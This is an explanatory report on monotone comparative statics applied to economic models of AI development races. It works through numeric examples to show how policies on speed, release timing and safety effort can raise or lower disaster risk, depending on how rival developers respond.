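# Monotone comparative statics and strategic complements in models of AI races

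## Why the direction of a policy's effect depends on how rivals respond

Comparative statics is the study of how the solution of a model changes when one of its conditions changes. For example, an economist might raise a tax in a model of a market and work out whether firms then sell more or less. Monotone comparative statics is the branch that looks for the direction of the change, not its size. Its results hold for whole families of models, which helps when nobody knows the exact formulas. Donald Topkis, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts, Chris Shannon and others developed the theory between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, mostly with firms and markets in mind.

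Monotone comparative statics is well suited to models of AI races, which are small mathematical descriptions of several developers who compete to build a powerful AI first while all running some risk of a disaster. Nobody has data from which to estimate the formulas, yet people use the models to argue about policy, and they usually want to know whether a measure would raise or lower the risk. The argument intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the usual worry about such calls, that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down. The paper also points to the opposite possibility, that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome restrain one another. A policy can have opposite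 effects depending on which of these describes how rivals respond.

### A race with a prize and a shared disaster

The players in a race model are developers, whom different authors call teams, firms or labs. Each chooses its speed, meaning the effort or share of resources it puts into advancing capability. In some models it also chooses its safety effort, which lowers the chance of disaster. Speed and safety effort compete for the same time and money. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a company that delays a model's release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. The developer that comes first wins a prize, and a disaster hurts everyone, no matter which developer caused it.

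*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of an AI race. Each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ.

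Suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the probability of disaster is also 0.5. With five teams and the same e and μ, safety falls to 0.2.

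The rest of this report uses two ideas from that calculation. A developer's best response is the choice that is best for it given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each developer, in which every choice is a best response to the rest, so no developer gains by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In the example, both teams would prefer that they both choose s = 1, since neither would then lose any chance of winning and there would be no disaster.

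Most newer models treat speed and safety separately. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each of N labs a choice of x, the share of its computing power that goes into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. Lab i's payoff is a product of three terms:

payoff of lab i = exp(−[H(x₁) + … + H(x_N)]/N) × exp(−rT(x_i)) × (B + Πp_i)

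The first term is the chance that no disaster happens, and it depends on every lab's research. H is the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chance of disaster, given that none has happened yet, added up over the whole period. The second term discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r until the date T when the lab arrives. In the third, B is what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p_i is the lab's chance of winning it, which rises with its head start over the others. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs each put 50 percent of their computing power into research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. One rule binding all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, would cut the research share to 0.06 percent and the risk to 6 percent. Gan imposed the 50 and 75 percent figures as inputs, so they are not a forecast, though the gap between the two regimes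 is informative.

### From one developer's choice to the risk of disaster

A policy that acts on one developer reaches the risk of disaster through three links. It changes that developer's choice, its rivals then respond, and all the choices together determine the risk. For two labs with speeds x₁ and x₂, write R(x₁, x₂) for the risk and b₂(x₁) for Lab 2's best response. If a policy moves Lab 1's speed a little, then risk changes, per unit of that speed, by

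∂R/∂x₁ + (∂R/∂x₂) × b₂′(x₁).

The first term is the effect of Lab 1's own speed, and the second is the effect of Lab 2's response. People who predict that a slowdown will lower risk often consider only the first term.

The direction of the third link depends on the sizes of the first two as well as their directions. Suppose the risk from three labs depends on their total speed, and Lab 1 slows by one unit. If each of the other two speeds up by 0.4 units, total speed falls by 0.2 and the policy works, but only slightly. If each speeds up by 0.6 units, total speed rises by 0.2, even though every lab moved in the same direction as before.

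Slower development can be more dangerous even when rivals slow down too. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), separates two sources of danger. The first is having a model of a certain capability in the world at all, and this danger builds up with every month the model is in use. The second is training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and this danger depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, which adds to the first danger and by itself leaves the second unchanged.

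Slowing down gives safety research more time. In Gan's race model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1. If the only danger is a steady 1 percent a month from models in use, and nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, the chance of disaster over the period rises from about 16.5 to about 19.8 percent, even though every lab has slowed. If safety learning proceeds at the rate in Gan's main scenario, the extra 4.1 months of learning multiply the danger of the last step in capability by about 0.7, and the delay may well reduce the overall risk. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan notes, nobody has measured in units of hazard.

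When firms also choose how much effort to put into safety, faster development need not mean greater risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at human level or above). But whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Someone who saw only that every firm had become faster therefore could not tell whether the risk had risen or fallen.

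In every model of an AI race, which way a policy moves the developers' choices is a separate question from which way it moves the risk of disaster.

### The calculus method and where it fails

The older way to answer the first question uses the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus about how the solution of an equation shifts when a constant in it shifts. Let a single developer choose x to maximize a payoff u(x, θ), where θ is a condition that policy can change, such as the fine for an accident. At the best choice a little more x neither helps nor hurts, so the derivative u_x is zero. After a small change in θ it must be zero again. Differentiating that requirement gives

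dx/dθ = −u_xθ / u_xx.

Here u_xx is the rate at which the gain from extra x changes as x grows. It is negative at a proper maximum, so the answer has the same sign as u_xθ, which measures whether a higher θ makes extra x more worthwhile. If a higher fine makes speed less worthwhile at the margin, the developer slows down.

The two-developer case requires solving both developers' conditions together. If θ enters only Lab 1's payoff, and the equilibrium is stable in the sense that successive responses shrink toward zero, Lab 1 moves in the direction that θ pushes it. Lab 2 moves in the same direction if its best response slopes upward and in the opposite direction if it slopes downward. This method is sufficient for many textbook markets. It requires smooth, concave payoffs (concave means that each extra unit of x is worth less than the one before) and a single solution strictly between the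 limits of what a developer can do, and race models often fail to meet these requirements.

The formula assumes an interior choice, where u_x is zero. In Gan's model with four or five labs instead of three, every lab puts 95 percent of its computing power into research, which is all that remains after safety, and would put in more if it could. A policy that makes speed only slightly less attractive therefore changes no lab's choice, and the formula does not apply.

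Concavity fails in a more misleading way in another of Gan's scenarios, where development at full speed takes 9 months instead of 18. Gan fits the strength of competition so that u_x = 0 at 50 percent research, but this point is a minimum of the payoff. A lab whose rivals choose 50 percent does better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing to the limit. Because u_xx is positive at the minimum, applying the formula there would give an answer with the wrong sign.

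Then there may be several solutions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players each develop either safely or unsafely throughout. Against a safe rival, a safe player earns 59 points on average, and an unsafe player earns 121.6 if no disaster wipes out its winnings. Against an unsafe rival, the figures are 5.4 and 68. Let p be the chance of disaster from unsafe play. If both players are safe, neither gains by switching when (1 − p) × 121.6 is at most 59, so p must be at least about 0.515. If both are unsafe, neither gains by switching when (1 − p) × 68 is at least 5.4, so p can be at most about 0.921. Between these two values, all-safe and all-unsafe play are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh find the same overlap in a richer model where two firms adjust their speed continuously, with racing and restraint both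 able to sustain themselves at intermediate levels of hazard. A policy might move the players from one equilibrium to the other, and a derivative taken at either one does not capture such a jump.

Harks and von Falkenhausen (2013) point out in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* that the method covers only small changes, even where all its requirements hold. A promise to halve one's research is too large a change for it. Monotone comparative statics handles changes of any size and replaces the smoothness and concavity requirements with conditions on how a developer ranks its options.

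### Strategic complements and strategic substitutes

What both methods share is an interest in the slope of the best response. The economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer gave its two signs their names in an article of 1985, which began as the working paper *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). Choices are strategic complements if more by one player makes more by another worth choosing, and strategic substitutes if more by one makes less by another worth choosing. In calculus terms, the test is the cross partial derivative ∂²u₁/∂x₁∂x₂, the effect of the rival's choice on the player's gain from a little more of its own. By the formula above, the slope of Player 1's best response is

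b₁′(x₂) = −(∂²u₁/∂x₁∂x₂) / (∂²u₁/∂x₁²).

The denominator is negative at a proper maximum, so the slope has the same sign as the cross partial. The best response therefore slopes upward when the cross partial is positive (strategic complements) and downward when it is negative (strategic substitutes).

Whether a rival's speed harms a lab is a separate question from whether the lab should respond with more speed or less. In nearly every race model, a rival's speed lowers the lab's chance of the prize and therefore its payoff, but this doesn't determine the lab's best response. The type of variable they choose, such as price or quantity, doesn't determine it either. *Multimarket Oligopoly* shows that competition in either variable can involve strategic complements or substitutes, depending on the shape of demand, although economists often associate prices with complements and quantities with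 substitutes.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer give the cleanest demonstration of how a rival's response can turn a benefit into a loss, though their example does not involve AI. Harks and von Falkenhausen restate it with all the numbers. Firm A can sell as much as it likes in market 1 at a fixed price of 50. In market 2 it competes with Firm B, and the price is 200 minus the two firms' combined output there. Each firm's cost is half the square of its total output across both markets, so its marginal cost equals that output.

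Initially, each firm sells 50 units in market 2 at a price of 100 and earns 3,750. A sells nothing in market 1 because its next unit would cost 50 to make and sell for exactly 50. Then the price in market 1 rises to 55. This seems entirely good for A, which could keep its output the same and be no worse off, provided that B did the same.

| | Price 50 in market 1 | Price 55, B's output held fixed | Price 55, B responds |
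|---|---|---|---|
| A's output in market 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| A's output in market 2 | 50 | 47.5 | 47 |
| B's output in market 2 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Price in market 2 | 100 | 102.5 | 102 |
| A's profit | 3,750 | 3,768.75 | 3,721.50 |
| B's profit | 3,750 | 3,875 | 3,901.50 |

The middle column shows the first link alone. With B's output held at 50 units, A shifts some of its output to market 1 and A's profit rises by 18.75. But B's best response is to sell (200 − A's output in market 2)/3 units, so B adds one unit for every three that A withdraws. Outputs in market 2 are therefore strategic substitutes, with a slope of −1/3. B's extra unit lowers the price of everything A still sells there and reduces A's profit by 47.25. This loss is larger than the initial gain, so the second link, B's response, reverses the sign of the effect on A's profit. If outputs had been strategic complements, B would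 have cut its output too, and A would have gained from both links.

The effect also depends on the size of the price change. A initially sells nothing in market 1, so a slightly higher price there gains it almost nothing, while even a small response from B lowers its profit. With a larger rise, A sells more at the higher price. At a price of 65, the same equations give A a profit of 3,793.50, which is more than it earned at 50, and A breaks even at a price a little under 62. Cutting the price from 50 to 49 has no effect, since A was not selling in market 1. The same policy instrument can therefore lower A's profit, raise it or leave it unchanged, while B's best response slopes downward throughout.

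Gan's race shows how the same test works for AI developers. Taking the logarithm of a lab's payoff does not change which choice is best, and it turns the product into a sum, in which only the prize term involves both a lab's own speed and its rival's. The lab's proportional gain from arriving slightly earlier is then in proportion to

Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp),

where p is its chance of winning. When a rival slows down, p rises, and two things happen. As long as p is below one half, the chance becomes easier to move, which favors more speed. But the lab also has a larger expected payoff for a disaster to destroy, which favors less.

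Which of these effects is larger depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a rival's slowdown raises a lab's chance of winning from one third to 0.4. If the prize is only as large as the lab's other value, the expression rises from 0.167 to 0.171, and the lab speeds up. If the prize is ten times as large, the expression falls from 0.51 to 0.48, and the lab slows down. Gan shows that for N labs that start level, speeds are complements when Π/B exceeds N(N − 2) and substitutes when it is smaller. With two labs, speeds are therefore always complements. With three, they are complements only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times.

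In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, they might speed up instead. Gan's main scenario, with three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, falls on the boundary, where rivals do not react to a small slowdown but do slow down when one lab makes a large cut.

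## One developer deciding when to release a model

If a developer has no rivals, or its rivals' plans are fixed, the only link between a policy and the risk of disaster left to work out is the first one, the developer's own choice. The developer has a finished model and chooses only its release date, x. The question is whether it releases earlier or later when a condition t increases, such as the cost of each month's delay.

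Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study a choice of this kind in *The Oracle's Gambit*. A lab has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Before releasing it to everyone, including attackers, the lab can give it to defenders, who repair the flaws. The lab benefits from giving defenders a longer head start but loses something with every delay in the public release. To find the value of a head start, Landolt and colleagues model a game between a defender and an attacker, played in rounds, and solve it backward from the last round. This gives no simple formula to differentiate, so the calculus method is of little use.

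### Increasing differences and Topkis's theorem

Donald Topkis proved a theorem in 1978 that covers such cases. A payoff f(x, t) has increasing differences if the gain from choosing a later date over an earlier one never shrinks as t rises. In symbols, if date b is later than date a and the condition rises from t₀ to t₁, then

f(b, t₁) − f(a, t₁) ≥ f(b, t₀) − f(a, t₀).

Topkis's theorem then implies that the best date never moves earlier when t rises. For smooth payoffs, the condition means that the cross partial derivative, which gave the sign in the calculus method, is never negative. But the theorem needs none of that method's assumptions, and the possible dates can be any set of numbers.

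*Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* (Sarver 2023) gives a short proof. Suppose month 9 is best at a low t and month 6 is best at a high t, so that raising t seems to make release earlier rather than later. Since month 9 is best at the low t, the gain from moving release from month 6 to month 9 must be at least zero there. By increasing differences, the gain from the same delay is at least as large at the high t. But month 6 is best at the high t, so the gain there can't be more than zero. The gain must therefore be exactly zero at both values of t, which means the two dates are equally good.

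Suppose a lab can give defenders a head start of zero, one, two or three months, which it values at 0, 5, 6 and 10. The third month adds a lot of value because that is when most users install the repairs. Each month costs the lab c in lost sales. A higher c reduces the payoff from a long head start more than from a short one, so the differences decrease in c, and the theorem applies with the direction reversed.

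| Head start | Payoff at c = 2 | Payoff at c = 2.5 | Payoff at c = 3 | Payoff at c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 months | 2 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −8 |

As c rises, the best head start drops from three months to one, skipping two, and then to none. Most small changes in c don't affect it. Someone who saw no response to a small tax on delay could easily conclude that the lab was insensitive to the cost of delay, even though a slightly larger tax would have cut the head start by two thirds.

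The argument about direction did not use the benefits of 0, 5, 6 and 10, so any other four numbers would have given the same answer. This makes the theorem useful for models with many uncertain parts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release models whose weights anyone can download, gives a welfare formula for a release window of length τ. The formula has seven terms, including the benefits and harms before and after release. K, the welfare lost per year of delay, appears only in the term −Kτ. A higher K therefore never lengthens the best window, and we can conclude this without estimating the other six terms.

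In models that weigh a benefit against a cost, a prediction about direction that holds for every linear benefit function often holds for every nonlinear one as well (Milgrom 1994, *Comparing Optima*). A simple formula therefore need not make the prediction fragile, though showing that it holds for one particular linear function would not be enough.

### When several dates are equally good

At c = 2.5 in the table, one month and three months are both best, so "the best date moves earlier" needs a definition that works for sets of dates. The usual one is the strong set order, in which a set B is higher than a set A if, for every a in A and every b in B, the later of the two dates belongs to B and the earlier belongs to A. When each set has a single member, this is the ordinary comparison of two numbers. With larger sets, it implies that the latest date in B is at least as late as the latest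 in A, and the earliest date in B is at least as late as the earliest in A.

In the example, the set of best head starts goes from {3} to {1, 3} to {1} as c rises from 2 to 3, and each set is lower than the one before. Some sets can't be ranked. For example, neither {2} nor {1, 3} is higher than the other, because 2 lies between 1 and 3 but isn't in {1, 3}. Topkis's theorem rules out a move between two such sets. It doesn't determine which of several tied dates a developer picks, so a lab at c = 2.5 might choose a head start of 1 or 3, and a careful prediction would include both.

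### Single crossing

Increasing differences is a condition on the sizes of gains, but a developer's choice depends only on how it ranks the dates. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) replaced it with a condition on rankings, the single crossing property. For any two dates, if the later one is at least as good as the earlier one at a low t, it is at least as good at every higher t, and if it is strictly better at the low t, it stays strictly better. The name comes from the graph of the gain from waiting against t, which can cross zero only once, from below.

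For a single choice, they prove that the set of best dates rises with t for every set of available dates if and only if single crossing holds. Their full theorem also covers several choices at once, such as a release date and an amount of testing, but then requires another condition on how the choices affect one another.

Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, show that single crossing is necessary if a prediction must hold no matter which dates are removed, though a prediction about one given set of dates can hold without it. Suppose single crossing fails for a pair of dates, say March and June. If those are the only two dates available, the developer picks June at a low t and March at a higher one, contrary to the prediction. But if April and May are available too, the developer might never choose March or June, in which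 case the failure would not affect the prediction.

Because single crossing depends only on rankings, it still holds after any rescaling of the payoff that keeps the order. Taking logarithms is one such rescaling if the payoff is positive. Suppose releasing now has a payoff of 10 and releasing in a year has a payoff of 12. A market slump then reduces these payoffs to 5 and 6.5. The gain from waiting falls from 2 to 1.5, so increasing differences fails if t measures the slump's depth. The gain in logarithms, however, rises from about 0.18 to about 0.26, because waiting now adds 30 percent to the payoff instead of 20. The logarithm of the payoff therefore has increasing differences, and Topkis's theorem applies to it. Since the payoff and its logarithm are largest at the same date, the theorem's prediction also holds for the original payoff. The logarithm in Gan's race model was harmless for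 the same reason.

The logarithm has to be taken after averaging over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a release now pays 9 or 1 with equal chance and a release next year pays 4 for certain. Releasing now pays 5 on average, so a developer that maximizes the average payoff releases now, and it would do the same if it maximized the logarithm of that average. But the average of the logarithms is about 1.10 for a release now and 1.39 for a release next year, so a developer that maximized it would be more cautious and wait.

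A payoff that satisfies the ordinal condition may stop satisfying it when another term is added. Quah and Strulovici, in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, work out when the sum of two payoffs that each have the property also has it. In the slump example, suppose waiting also costs 1.8 in both good times and bad. In good times waiting still wins, by 10.2 to 10, but in the slump it loses, by 4.7 to 5. The slump now brings the release forward, even though the added cost doesn't depend on the slump. As Quah and Strulovici note, a prediction needs increasing differences if it has to hold whatever cost someone later adds to the model. People often extend race models by adding terms such as a fine, a subsidy or a liability rule, so it matters which of the two conditions a result relies on.

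### Impatience and interval dominance

Does a more impatient developer release sooner? It seems obvious that it does, yet single crossing fails in this case. Let u(s) be the net benefit of waiting at time s, meaning what the developer gains by still holding the model back, less what it would earn if the model were out. With a discount rate r, the value of releasing at date x is

V(x, r) = ∫₀ˣ e^(−rs) u(s) ds.

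The candidates for the best release date are the moments when u turns from positive to negative, and these are the same for every r. A different r can still change which candidate is best. The implicit function theorem does not capture this and gives an effect of exactly zero, because it only covers how each candidate moves as r changes.

In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, Quah and Strulovici (2013) use a project with a gain, then a loss, then another gain to show what goes wrong. Suppose waiting is worth 3 a year in the first year, while testers find the worst flaws. It is worth −4 in the second year, because the remaining flaws are hard to find and customers are leaving, and 5 in the third, because better testing tools have arrived.

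| Release | r = 0 | r = 0.25 a year | r = 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After year one | 3 | 2.65 | 2.36 |
| After year two | −1 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| After year three | 4 | 2.58 | 1.90 |

A developer that doesn't discount the future waits three years, since the gain of 5 at the end exceeds the loss of 4 in the middle. At a discount rate of 0.5, it releases after one year. Its choice changes where e^(−r) = 4/5, at a rate of about 0.22. So far, greater impatience leads to earlier release, as one would expect.

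Suppose a regulator allows release only at once or after a two-year review. With no discounting, waiting two years is worth −1, so the patient developer releases at once. At a discount rate of 0.5, waiting is worth about 0.45, because discounting shrinks the loss in the second year more than the gain in the first, so the impatient developer takes the review. Single crossing fails for this pair of dates because the impatient developer waits longer.

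When the developer can choose any date, this reversal can't affect the choice, because a developer who can stop after year one would never stop after year two. Quah and Strulovici's interval dominance order therefore requires single crossing between an earlier date x′ and a later date x″ only if, under the original condition, x″ is at least as good as every date from x′ to x″. The corresponding theorem has the same form as Milgrom and Shannon's. Apart from a mild technical requirement, the set of best dates rises on every unbroken stretch of the calendar exactly when interval dominance holds.

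The example can be checked by lowering r from 0.5 to 0, which makes the developer more patient. At r = 0.5, year one is better than both year two and year three. Neither of those needs comparing with "at once", because year one lies in between, and year three needs no comparison with year one because it is worse. Only adjacent dates are left to compare. Year one is better than "at once" at both rates, as required. Year two is worse than year one at r = 0.5, so that pair imposes no requirement. Year three is better than year two at both rates, by 1.90 to 0.45 at r = 0.5 and by 4 to −1 at r = 0. So making the developer more patient never brings release forward.

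Those are only four dates. For a continuous calendar, there is a test that uses derivatives. Let f be the payoff under the old condition and g the payoff under the new one. Interval dominance holds if

g′(x) ≥ α(x) f′(x)

for some function α that is positive and never decreases. If α equals 1 everywhere, the test gives increasing differences, and any other positive constant gives single crossing. Letting α grow with x is what makes interval dominance weaker. In the stopping problem, lowering the rate from r₁ to r₂ multiplies the slope of V at date x by e^((r₁ − r₂)x), which is positive and grows with x. The test therefore holds for any pattern of gains and losses, however often it changes sign.

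Growing weights are harmless because x″ has to pass the test only if it is at least as good as every earlier date back to x′. This means that from any of those dates, the rest of the wait is worthwhile, so putting more weight on the later parts of the wait can only help.

A constant chance of losing the project has the same effect as impatience. If an outside event could end the project at a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, with no gains or losses afterward, the developer should add 0.25 to its discount rate. Raising this hazard rate never delays a release, and in the example, raising it from zero to 0.25 is enough to move the release from year three to year one.

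### Exceptions to the rule about patience

In their 2013 paper, Quah and Strulovici extend the result to uncertain benefits that the developer learns about over time. A more patient decision maker experiments longer with an option of unknown value before switching to a safe one. Testing a model of unknown quality before release has this structure, so the extension applies to much of what developers do.

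Besides an open calendar, the result also requires that release itself not have a negative value. Suppose a developer has promised a release within the year and must pay damages when it comes, 1 if it releases today and 1.5 if it waits the full year. Without discounting, it releases today. At a discount rate of 0.5, the later payment is worth only 0.91 today, so impatience leads the developer to delay release.

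Another limit appears when the developer can control how fast the work goes. In an example by Quah and Strulovici, someone can hurry through a poor early stage at a small loss to reach a profitable stage sooner. A very impatient person won't accept the loss, but a more patient one might, and would then finish the profitable stage and stop earlier. Similarly, a patient lab that pays for faster testing could release before an impatient lab that doesn't, so its early release would be poor evidence of impatience.

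### A rival's date that the developer does not know

Quah and Strulovici also apply interval dominance to a firm choosing a launch date while a rival prepares a similar product. The rival doesn't respond to the firm, so this is still a problem with one decision maker (a contest in which both sides choose their timing is harder). Suppose a model released after one, two or three years earns 4, 6 or 6.5 if the rival hasn't launched earlier, and 1 otherwise.

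If the developer thinks the rival's three possible launch years, from earliest to latest, have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, its expected payoffs from the three release dates are 4, 3.5 and 2.1, and it releases after one year. If the probabilities are 20, 30 and 50 percent, the payoffs are 4, 5 and 3.75, and it waits two years. The developer generally waits longer when its beliefs shift toward a later rival launch in such a way that the ratio of the new probability to the old one rises with the launch date. In this example, the ratios are 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

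News that a rival's launch has slipped on average could lead a developer to release sooner. Suppose the rival has a 10, 80 and 10 percent chance of launching after one, two and three years, respectively. The average is 2 years, and the developer waits two years. If the chances change to 45, 5 and 50 percent, the average rises slightly to 2.05 years, but an early launch becomes much more likely, and the developer releases after one year.

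Single crossing would be enough for this problem only if losing to a later rival were never worse than losing to an earlier one. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a rival that takes longer may release a stronger model and leave the developer less of the market. Interval dominance doesn't require it.

### Comparing only two regimes

Policy debates often compare two options, such as a tax and a subsidy, rather than every rate between them. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, published in *Econometrica*, show that such a comparison requires weaker assumptions than Milgrom and Shannon made. Their condition is weaker when a developer makes several choices together, but for a single choice like the release date it is the same as single crossing.

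When there are several choices, Milgrom and Shannon require them to reinforce one another under both regimes. Amir and Rietzke require this in only one problem, which can be hypothetical but must lie between the two regimes in the single crossing sense. For a tax and a subsidy, the natural problem in between is one with no policy. If, without a policy, delay and testing reinforce each other or at least do not conflict, then a subsidy that rises with both leads to at least as much of each as a tax that rises with both. The formulas for the tax and the subsidy can otherwise have any shape.

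The theorem achieves this generality by comparing only two regimes, without establishing how choices change between them. Suppose testing costs a developer 1 and delaying release costs it 3, with no other effects. A grant pays 1.5 to a developer that only tests and 3 to one that delays, whether or not it also tests. The developer then tests without delaying, for a net gain of 0.5. If the grant doubles, testing alone brings a net gain of 2, delay alone brings 3, and both together bring 2, so the developer delays and stops testing. Each grant produces at least as much testing and delay as no grant, as the theorem requires, but the larger grant produces less testing than the smaller one. A finding that a subsidy works better than a tax therefore doesn't show that a larger subsidy would work better still.

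### Whether a later release is a safer one

These theorems all concern the release date, but whether a later date lowers the risk depends on what happens while the developer waits. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, harm to the defender depends on the gap between its AI and the attacker's, not on how good their AI is overall. If the developer withholds the new model from everyone, both sides keep the previous generation and no gap opens. If the developer releases it to everyone, both sides improve together, but the attacker keeps a structural advantage because it only has to make an attack work, while the defender must write a repair, test it and wait for users to install it. The defender gets a head start only if it has the new model and the attacker doesn't.

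The same delay in public release, caused by the same fall in the cost of delay, can therefore protect a lot of software or add no head start. In one real case of protection, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The direction follows from the longer route that a repair has to take, while the size depends on the capabilities of the two sides, which were estimated by a panel of language models.

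In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies the similar problem of when to pause development for a fixed period of safety research. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but its findings may lose value as models change. In a later pause, researchers have stronger models to work with and their findings have less time to go out of date, but all development before the pause goes without that protection. Either date can be safer, depending in part on how quickly safety findings go out of date.

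## One developer dividing compute between capability and safety

While a developer holds a model back, it also has to decide how to use its compute, the chips and electricity that AI work runs on. Let x be the compute it puts into capability and y the compute it puts into safety. A policy aimed at one usually changes the other too. Amir and Rietzke split the overall change into a direct effect, which is how much each choice would change if the other stayed fixed, and an indirect effect, which is how much each changes in response to the other. The direction of the overall change is easy to predict when the indirect effect adds to the direct one.

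### Why capability and safety reinforce each other

Suppose a developer puts effort x into capability and y into safety, and collects a prize V(x) only if no disaster occurs, which has probability σ(y). The expected prize is σ(y)V(x). One more unit of capability adds σ(y)V′(x) to it, an amount that is larger when the system is safer. One more unit of safety likewise adds more when the prize is larger. The cross partial derivative, σ′(y)V′(x), is positive, so the two efforts are complements.

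This depends on the disaster destroying the prize. If the developer kept the prize after an accident and only paid damages D, its payoff would be V(x) − (1 − σ(y))D. The cross partial would then be zero, so a safer system would give the developer no extra reason to build a more capable one.

With two choices, it takes some care to say what "more" means, since neither (4, 1) nor (1, 4) is higher than the other. A set of options is a lattice if, for any two options in it, it also contains the option with the larger amount of each effort and the option with the smaller amount of each. For (4, 1) and (1, 4), those are (4, 4) and (1, 1). A developer that can buy as much compute as it likes for either use is choosing from a lattice. Its payoff f is supermodular if

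f(4, 4) + f(1, 1) ≥ f(4, 1) + f(1, 4)

and the same holds for every other group of four options built in this way. Rearranging the inequality shows that raising capability from 1 to 4 gains at least as much when safety effort is 4 as when it is 1. In other words, the choices have increasing differences with each other.

Quasisupermodularity is the version of supermodularity that uses only rankings. If (4, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1), then (4, 4) must be at least as good as (1, 4), and if the first preference is strict, the second must be too. Milgrom and Shannon need this extra condition when a developer makes several choices at once. If it holds and each choice also has single crossing with the policy, all the choices move in the same direction.

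Like single crossing, quasisupermodularity can fail once a cost is added, so a prediction that holds at every price of compute requires supermodularity. Suppose a developer gets 0 from neither effort, 5 from capability alone, 6 from safety alone and 8 from both. The payoff is quasisupermodular because adding either effort raises it, with or without the other. It is not supermodular, because capability adds 5 without safety but only 2 with it. If capability costs 3, adding it raises the payoff from 0 to 2 without safety but lowers it from 6 to 5 with safety, so the payoff is no longer quasisupermodular.

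### Risk compensation

Complementarity has an awkward consequence when somebody else finds a way to make AI safer. Let A measure the quality of the safety methods that everyone can use, and let x now measure capability by what it is worth to the developer. The developer also has an existing business worth 1, which a disaster would destroy. If the chance of no disaster is e^(−x/A), the payoff is

e^(−x/A) × (1 + x).

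The logarithm of this is ln(1 + x) − x/A. A higher A shrinks the penalty on each unit of capability, so the logarithm has increasing differences in x and A. By Topkis's theorem, better safety methods therefore never lead the developer to choose less capability. Here the developer chooses x = A − 1 whenever A is at least 1.

| Quality of safety methods, A | Capability chosen | Risk if capability stayed at 1 | Risk at the chosen capability | Risk if capability cannot exceed 3 |
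|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 22% | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 3% | 62% | 10% |

If the developer did not react, doubling A from 2 to 4 would cut the risk from 39 to 22 percent. Instead, it builds a more capable system and the risk rises to 53 percent. Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called risk compensation. Topkis's theorem establishes only that capability goes up. Whether the extra capability outweighs the better safety methods depends on the formula. Without the existing business, for instance, the developer would choose x = A and face a risk of 63 percent at every A, because the extra capability would exactly cancel the benefit of better safety methods.

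The last column of the table adds a limit on capability. Once the developer reaches this limit, better safety methods reduce risk because the developer can't respond by increasing capability further. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which introduces an interactive model of AI competition, calls such a limit a performance boundary. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already pushing capability as far as it will go. A small safety improvement is more likely to encourage a fairly cautious developer to take risks. The boundary may also move if safer methods lead researchers to develop new technologies, and developers would then offset some of the safety gain by increasing capability again.

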